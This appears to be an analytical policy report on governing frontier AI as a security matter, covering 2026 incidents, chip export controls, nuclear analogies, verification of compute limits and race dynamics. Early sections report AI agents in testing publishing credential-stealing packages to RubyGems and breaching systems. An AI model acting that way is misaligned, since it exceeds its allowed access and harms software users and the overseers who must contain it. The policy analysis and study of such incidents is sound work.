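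Executives also care about their reputations and their own lives, so many would take more precautions than this calculation suggests. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, because insurers would charge careless firms more. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion either, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Governments therefore need some way to act before the largest harms happen.

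### Whether regulators can learn in time

Most of the 2026 incidents were the kind of early failure regulators hope to learn from. They did limited damage, and people changed their practices afterwards. AISI is building monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and it no longer grants internet access by default. OpenAI deactivated its prototype and tightened its controls. California's Executive Order N-9-26 required officials to recommend a new definition of a reportable incident that would cover breaches like the one at Hugging Face.

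The order of events is less encouraging. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. A breach of an Australian government health portal followed in June. The Institute for Law & AI notes that both incidents came to light only after the Hugging Face breach in July. An article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes what looks like a similar case at Anthropic, which reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents that had begun in April.

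Regulators cannot learn from failures that companies do not notice or disclose. They also need to know when a failure is serious enough to require action. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, argued in May that the government should spend a little time "watching and learning" before imposing strict rules. This is good advice if the technology changes slowly enough for the lessons to stay relevant, but evidence from the AI laboratories suggests that it may not.

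OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The overall rate doubled in seven months, whereas the FDA took six years to finalise its system for updating AI devices.

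METR examined another measure, pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting text it has not seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas for how models improve with size and training would suggest that the decline should slow.

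Both measures suggest that AI progress is speeding up, and neither gives regulators a reason to expect more time. But they do not show that AI research as a whole is going twice or seven times as fast, because researchers choose which tasks to give to an agent, and their hardest problems take much longer than four hours. The loss figures measure how well models predict OpenAI's own code, which has no simple relationship to how dangerous the models are.

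Most businesses are changing much more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that only 16% of employees use it at work every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

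AI can progress rapidly in laboratories while other organizations adopt it slowly. If a bank takes three years to trust a new model, its regulator has three years to study it. But slow adoption gives regulators no extra time to deal with harms that begin with attackers or inside a laboratory, which are the harms that most worry advocates of the security framing.

### Expert estimates of extinction risk

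Learning from failures is a poor strategy if the first serious failure could be too severe to recover from. Nobody can measure how likely that is, so researchers have asked people for their estimates.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median rose to 10% for a question about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI. The higher figure makes little sense, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. This suggests that many respondents gave rough impressions rather than considered forecasts.

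*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament that gave participants much longer to think. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their lower estimate seriously, but it comes mostly from questions about the near future. They also underestimated AI, giving it only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with about 9% from the experts. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This suggests that the superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction.

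Some people closer to the technology are more worried. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk above 10% within a decade, more than 25 times the superforecasters' figure for a much longer period. A government cannot work out how much to spend on prevention from estimates this far apart. But with about eight billion people alive, even a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Someone who accepted the lowest of these estimates would still have a strong reason not to rely entirely on learning from mistakes.

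### What would settle each condition

To learn whether serious harms arise in regulated uses, researchers most need better incident reports. If developers had to report every major incident and near miss, including those in testing, researchers could check how often a sector regulator had the authority to prevent the harm. The sectoral approach would look adequate if almost all the serious cases came from banks, hospitals and other regulated users. More cases like the Hugging Face breach would count against it.

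Researchers could also test the claim that defences at the target are enough. They could let current models attack realistic, offline copies of hospital and electricity networks that meet their regulators' security standards. For biology, they need larger trials with current models and participants who have some laboratory training. These trials could use harmless tasks, as the existing ones did.

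Testing whether regulators can learn in time would require measuring how long it takes to get from the first sign of a new kind of failure to a rule that prevents it, and comparing that delay with the speed of AI progress. If agents began to complete research projects lasting weeks, and models improved faster as a result, a delay of several years would be too long. Regulators could wait for more evidence if a shortage of chips or slow experiments held progress back.

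It would also help to know whether developers are correcting the failures they find. AISI's replays are a promising way to find out, because they put successive models in the same situation. They would be more informative if researchers could disguise the tests so that models did not recognise them. A steady fall in attacks under those conditions would be good evidence that correcting early failures was making later models safer.

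## Whether AI can be controlled as nuclear material is

Governments could try to prevent an AI disaster by acting before anyone trains a dangerous model. They already do this with nuclear weapons by controlling the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. The danger of AI does not by itself show that governments should control it by the same means, although people who think AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons often draw that conclusion.

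An engineered virus might kill as many people as a nuclear war, but it can be grown from a sample too small to see, so inspectors cannot track it by weight as they do nuclear material. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but has no inspectors. Controls on AI can also appeal to people who do not believe it could cause extinction. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and an official could support this simply to keep America ahead.

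### How inspectors guard nuclear material

Getting the material is usually the hardest part of making a nuclear bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while bomb makers want about 90%, and enriching it that far takes a plant full of centrifuges. Plutonium comes from reactors, and extracting it from the spent fuel takes another specialised plant. A country with neither material cannot build a bomb, even if it has the expertise.

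The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity before anyone could turn it into a weapon, which means within about a month for material that is ready to use.

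Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors check nuclear material. Governments declare how much they have and where it is. Inspectors then visit the sites, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and install cameras. At a large plant, they also need seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything, because measurement alone is too imprecise. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements could be off by 1%, the error could reach 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

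The system has worked well at declared sites. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. The system was weaker at detecting secret sites. Iraq came close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and outsiders discovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities.

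Many countries have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit far more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and test them for traces of nuclear material. Baker reports no known major failure of this stronger system, but it has rarely been tested. Iran was the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme under it, and inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three suspected sites there.

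### Why the Baruch Plan failed and the 1968 treaty worked

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for nuclear control. An international authority would control uranium from the mine onwards and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was working.

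The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Baruch's timetable would have required Soviet leaders to admit inspectors and abandon their own weapons programme while the United States still had its bombs. According to a study that Hatz reviews, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Historians also blame the plan's failure on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

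The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, was much less ambitious. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but had to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and could expect help with it. Some of these members feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so nuclear powers volunteered to accept inspections at their own commercial plants.

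By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and neither stood to gain if more countries got the bomb. According to the study Hatz cites, this shared interest made a treaty possible. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is probably only part of the explanation, because American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build their own weapons.

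The AI rivalry looks more like the nuclear rivalry of 1946 than that of 1968. The United States is ahead, and a treaty that froze everyone at their present level would keep it there. Chinese leaders could object to such a treaty for the same reason Soviet leaders objected to the Baruch Plan. They might be more willing to accept it if the Americans made early concessions, such as opening their data centres to inspectors first or relaxing chip controls as inspections began. President Trump has said he would prefer not to combine efforts with China while America leads, so such an offer is unlikely for now.

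The 1968 treaty is also a poor model for anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI. It did not stop the superpowers from building more weapons, and the world's stock of warheads grew to a peak of roughly 70,000 in 1986. A similar treaty for AI might keep frontier models from terrorists and smaller states without stopping the American and Chinese companies most likely to build superintelligence.

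The later treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for restraining the leaders in AI, because in them rivals accepted inspections as well as limits on their weapons. Under agreements such as New START, each side declared where its missiles were and let the other inspect them a set number of times a year. Inspectors counted a missile's warheads while a soft cover hid their design.

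### Three differences between AI and nuclear technology

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to nuclear-style controls on AI because of its breadth of use, its inputs and its strategic value. The table compares these and other features.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum | Falls as training methods improve |
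| Sign of a dangerous purpose | High enrichment | Often none, because the same chips and models have many uses |
| Making another copy | Takes more uranium or plutonium | Takes only a copy of the weights |
| Strategic value | Large from the first bomb | Grows with performance |
| Main developers | Governments | Private companies |

Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while businesses in almost any field could use AI. Governments that accept strict controls on a specialised technology may refuse them for one that much of their economy depends on. Supporters of controls can reply that inspectors need only monitor the training of frontier models, which takes thousands of specialised chips, and not the hospitals or other organisations that use existing models.

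That is a good answer to the worry about cost, but AI's many uses create another difficulty. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% knows that it is not ordinary power station fuel. No measure that simple distinguishes a model that designs medicines from one that designs pathogens, and a single model may do both. A compute threshold would restrict both uses equally.

A more serious objection is that AI lacks an input that suppliers can withhold. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, in which suppliers sell material for power stations and refuse it to countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if buyers cannot go elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but other countries may learn to make them, and better algorithms can partly replace them. Knowledge of how to train a model also spreads more easily than plutonium.

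Nuclear controls have never been perfect either. Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. But the controls made the weapons slower and more expensive to build, which may have discouraged other countries. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls delay competitors from catching up, and say the question is how to use the extra time. People who want to negotiate a treaty or make AI safer could use it for that, provided the delay lasts years rather than months.

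AI also differs from nuclear weapons in strategic value. Even one old, crude bomb transforms a country's position in the world. AI is more like the combustion engine, in that a better version is more useful but an ordinary one changes little. This makes it hard to decide when a country has acquired AI that others should have kept from it.

A gradual improvement can still cross an important threshold. A model that gets slightly better at biology might reach the point where a novice can follow its instructions successfully. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, although they consider it ambiguous and unproven. Restraint could even be easier because AI's value increases gradually. A government that stopped at today's best models would still have very useful AI, while one that renounces nuclear weapons has none.

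### Chips as the nearest thing to uranium

In some ways, advanced chips are easier to control than uranium, which is mined in many countries. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the production of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) therefore considers it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. Ownership of existing chips is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

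Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Researchers compare different chips by counting "H100-equivalents", each with the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, at about 2.8 million of the roughly 20 million worldwide.

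Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs of one of China's largest AI data centres. They then estimated how much heat the units could remove and how many chips that would allow. Their estimate was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

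Horowitz and Kahn expected Chinese companies to catch up eventually, but this may take a long time. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of advanced memory limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Smuggled and rented chips

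Smuggling is the main evidence that governments cannot control chips well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute and eight times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI started with chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported missing, and assumed these were between 10% and 80% of the real total. It made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much they sold. The two methods gave similar answers, which is reassuring, although both relied partly on the same news reports.

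Other evidence suggests that the leaks continue. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

Chinese companies can sometimes get advanced chips without smuggling them. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that two of Nvidia's American customers had Chinese owners. A company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, which is not possible with uranium.

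The US government tried to close this gap in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for many American buyers. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

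The export controls are in one respect harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China has not agreed to them and buying restricted chips is legal there. If China supported a treaty, its police and customs officers would presumably be responsible for stopping the trade. But any treaty would have to deal with the chips that smugglers have already brought in, and no government has a list of them.

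### Shrinking requirements and copied weights

The IAEA's significant quantities have stayed useful for decades because a bomb always needs a certain amount of nuclear material. An equivalent compute threshold for AI would soon be out of date. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year.

Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips, and that inspectors use that number as their significant quantity. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers have already moved more than six times that many chips into China, though probably to scattered customers. If the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, about 3,700 chips would be enough after three years. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, about 1,700 would be enough after one year and 28 after two.

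The higher rate would make control through chips hopeless within a couple of years. The lower one would give governments some time, but they would still have to keep reducing the limit and inspecting smaller sites. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would also require restricting AI research. That would be harder to enforce than limits on chips, because researchers can work on algorithms almost anywhere.

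Control becomes even harder once the model is trained. Training might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

Disarmament is harder for the same reason. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, and inspectors could compare the uranium it handed over with the records of what it had produced. A government that deleted a dangerous model would have no comparable way to prove that it had kept no copy. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent such models from being trained rather than hope to contain them afterwards. This seems right for any regime based on hardware, and it means governments would have to agree before they knew exactly what they were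 preventing.

### Whether inspectors could verify a limit on AI

In his 2023 study of nuclear inspections, Mauricio Baker argued that inspecting AI could become about as hard as inspecting nuclear weapons, which governments have managed to do. He considered only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips. He expected opposition on three grounds.

One obstacle to inspecting AI is secrecy. AI companies and armed forces would worry that inspectors might steal their models or learn too much about their data centres. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which was at least as sensitive. Another obstacle is cost, but by Baker's rough calculation, AI inspections could cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less, if inspectors visited only large data centres. The third is the lack of laws and precedents. The IAEA had the same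 problem and started with research reactors, then added other declared sites and eventually looked for secret ones.

His optimism depends on engineers inventing secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data. It also depends on governments setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly. The history supports starting small, but it cannot show that the technology will work.

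*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the technical side of verification in more detail. Inspectors would have to check that declared data centres were being used as their owners said, and that there were no undeclared ones. The paper proposes six ways of gathering evidence, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once.

- Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do.
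- Devices on the cables between chips could check the data passing through.
- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs of activity.
- Whistleblowers could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could look for secret projects.

The last three need little new technology, but a determined government might intimidate its employees or choose loyal ones. The first three would be harder to fool in principle, but in 2025 many of the devices did not exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

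Later work has made some progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that inspectors could start visiting data centres now, though these visits take a lot of labour and cannot show what happens between them. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding level of checking, which includes continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device, not yet a working product, that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world so that both sides could trust the record.

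*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reported a laboratory test of the power-sensor approach. A sensor recorded the electric current going into one Nvidia chip, and software compared it with recordings of permitted work. The system flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was doing prohibited training, even when the training was disguised. But if the operator had corrupted the recordings of permitted work, the system could miss hidden training without any sign that something was wrong.

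This is an encouraging result for one chip and a small model, but the system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour if inspectors monitored every chip separately. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. Inspectors could also reduce false alarms by combining signals from many chips, but nobody has yet shown that this works in a real data centre.

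*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends finding secret data centres by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. The satellite study of Horinger shows that outsiders can estimate the size of a known site, but Huawei was not trying to hide it. A government that wanted to hide its chips could put them underground or spread them among ordinary offices. *Mechanisms to Verify* also warns that highly capable AI might help a cheating government defeat the inspectors' equipment, which uranium cannot do.

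Baker's argument still looks reasonable for a limit on very large training runs, if governments begin preparing soon, but much weaker for small clusters and existing models. Few of the preparations he recommends have been made, and there is not even a limited international inspection system for AI.

### Uses of an imperfect comparison

Much of this argument is about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons closely enough to be governed by similar institutions. Hatz reviewed 43 works, found that many researchers use nuclear history for other purposes, and sorted their work into four areas.

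| Area | Example of what researchers study |
|---|---|
| The early years of a powerful technology | Physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence and arms races |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties |
| Safety regulation within a country | The oversight of nuclear power stations |

Hatz argues for comparing AI with nuclear technology even where the two differ, partly because nuclear strategists developed precise ideas about deterrence and stability that researchers can use to describe those differences. The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage borrows from those ideas.

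Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, despite its strict security. Toby Ord takes this as a warning against leaving safety research until powerful AI is nearly ready. Rivals would probably be close behind by then, so the leading laboratory would have little time for it. His argument depends on spies being able to steal ideas, which is at least as easy with software as it was with bombs.

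Hatz's conclusion is convincing about research, but it doesn't justify proposals that copy a nuclear institution directly. Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits, including the difficulty of monitoring software and the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement. An agency that inspected only the largest data centres would avoid some of these problems, but it would need to define what it counted instead of nuclear material and have a way to revise the threshold every year.

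Researchers who study safety within a country are more optimistic. Nuclear power regulators expect operators to show in advance that their plants are safe enough, and to report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. Some researchers want AI developers to have similar duties, which a government could impose on its own companies without waiting for a treaty.

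## What the security framing does to policy and public attention

Critics say that describing AI as a threat to a nation or to humanity draws public attention away from harms that people already suffer, pushes countries into a race, gives too much power to secretive officials and weakens established safety standards. Supporters say a serious danger needs the attention, money and expertise that security language brings. Researchers have tested the claim about public attention in large experiments, but most of the evidence on the other claims is historical or theoretical.

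### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

*Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is that fear of a machine takeover leaves people less attention for biased software, misinformation and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

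Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

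The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

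Five of the six ratings for immediate harm rose, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. Only the February increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons. The one drop, in May, narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051) and did not recur in June. The June experiment was larger, and its participants rated all the listed outcomes, whereas earlier participants rated only one of each kind. But it included no Britons, so it cannot rule out a distraction effect limited to Britain.

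Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming news, because participants read only five headlines before answering.

People can worry about both bias and extinction, but legislators' time and research money are limited. A committee that holds a hearing on one has less time for the other. The evidence that the security framing diverts time or money is much thinner than the evidence on public concern. The clearest case is Britain's AI Security Institute, which gave up work on bias, but ministers said other parts of the department dealt with it, so the total amount of work may not have fallen.

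American analysts have made similar complaints about security policy itself. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors could divert money and political effort from repairing weak computer systems. Just Security argued that the Trump administration had concentrated on winning the AI race against China and neglected democratic control of frontier AI. Both warnings are plausible, but neither source measures any loss of money or attention. The administration's June 2026 order on AI security also told agencies to help rural hospitals and local utilities defend themselves, so a government can pursue AI security and strengthen weak systems at the same time.

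### How fear of a rival produces a race

Whether two countries race to build superintelligence can depend on which danger they fear more. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. The tables below show the payoffs for two countries, A and B, with A's payoff listed first. Higher numbers are better.

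Suppose both states fear the technology most. These are Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by holding back and 1 by racing. Each state should therefore do what it expects the other to do. Holding back doesn't require perfect trust. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine.

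Now suppose each state fears the other more than anything else. Being the only one to get superintelligence would remove that fear, so that outcome is worth 12 instead of 2, and everything else stays the same.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each now do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

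Katzke and Futerman think the first table is closer to the truth. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country. If so, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of the system would be a disaster for the country that built it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge could overpower their country's democratic institutions. Winning alone would therefore be worth much less than it appears.

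This is a good reply to supporters of a race, since it starts from their own assumption. But a government might still race if it thought an agreement was unlikely. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it. By the same reasoning, an agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% should make them stop.

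In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They varied how far ahead one state was, how much the winner would gain, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the technology was.

When both states considered a loss of control bad enough, each paused out of self-interest. When they feared it less and were almost level, both raced. In some cases the leader paused but the state behind raced, because the pause gave it a chance to overtake. That last result weakens the hope that an American pause would lead China to pause too. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

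The models suggest that a leader who stresses the danger of losing control might make restraint look more valuable, while talk of dominating the world might make winning look more valuable. But they do not show that speeches change what governments want. Leaders may already fear a rival and choose their words accordingly.

### When states have treated a danger as a threat to everyone

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why governments so often fail to act against threats to humanity as a whole. His dissertation abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, concludes that macrosecuritization, the framing of a danger as a security threat to all humanity, fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the threat. No world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their agreement depends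 on the stability of the balance of power, the influence of those pressing each security case at home, and what leaders believe about the danger.

Sears examined the Biological Weapons Convention, AI since 2014, and the attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, which ended with the failed Baruch Plan. The online essay *Against Aschenbrenner* uses Sears's work to criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's picture of an AI struggle between the United States and China. It argues that this picture makes the dangerous race he describes more likely.

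Three cases, one of them unfinished, cannot establish a general rule, and there are other explanations for the failures. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a journal article building on Sears's work, points out that people disagreed about how dangerous nuclear weapons were when they were new. President Truman was only half persuaded that they needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had come to depend on the weapons. If this explanation is right, warning about a threat to humanity early could help, even between rivals. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds the existing explanations too piecemeal and looks instead at how people think about humanity's future.

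Biological weapons are the main counterexample to the idea that national security always gets in the way of cooperation. According to Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, President Nixon announced the end of all American offensive biological weapons programmes in 1969. Some months later, partly because of the biologist Matthew Meselson, he also ended military research into toxins, poisons that come from living things or from a laboratory. Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* traces how the administration reached these decisions.

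One government acted first, alone and for its own reasons, and the Biological Weapons Convention came afterwards. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975 as the first international ban on an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that the treaty had 189 members by May 2025.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was unusually easy because the United States already had nuclear weapons and would lose little, whatever the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union then joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly kept a huge biological weapons programme. American and Chinese leaders expect far more from AI than Nixon expected from biological weapons, so they are less likely to give it up alone and would lose more if the other side cheated.

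### Secrecy and executive power

Securitization theorists expect that appeals to survival will make secrecy easier to justify. American policy in 2026 fits this fairly well. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test to decide which models the government should examine before release. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the public might never see the test's benchmarks. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, lists the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency among the bodies that develop the benchmarks.

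It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to get a particular score. But those risks don't justify keeping the rules secret too. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that export controls have had published thresholds for decades, such as the length of encryption keys. A company could look up whether it needed a licence without learning any military secrets.

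Tech Policy Press accepts that it is reasonable for governments to review powerful models before release. It distinguishes a proper process, with public thresholds, deadlines and accountability, from official discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. The American system has a deadline of up to 30 days but no public threshold. A columnist for Semafor compared the system unfavourably with how medicines and cars are tested, but suspected that officials had little to hide because they did not yet know how to test the models properly.

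Officials can maintain secrecy more easily when they can describe a difficult choice as a technical one. Fidler and Kristoffersen warn that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about policy. Their warning applies to the bills in Congress, which differ on who should have the power to halt a model, and calling the problem cybersecurity does not help anyone choose between them.

Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Its developer could release it to everyone, release it only to hospitals and security firms, or withhold it. Each choice exposes different people to risk, and computer security experts have no special authority to decide whose safety comes first. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic made such a choice without a public debate.

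*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a wider trend, a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access to AI models out of open politics. In *Locked Down*, Leicht doubts that anyone planned this. He thinks that officials and companies improvise and then often undo part of what they did, but that some of the extra control usually remains. The controls on Anthropic fit this description, since the government withdrew them within weeks but kept new commitments from the company.

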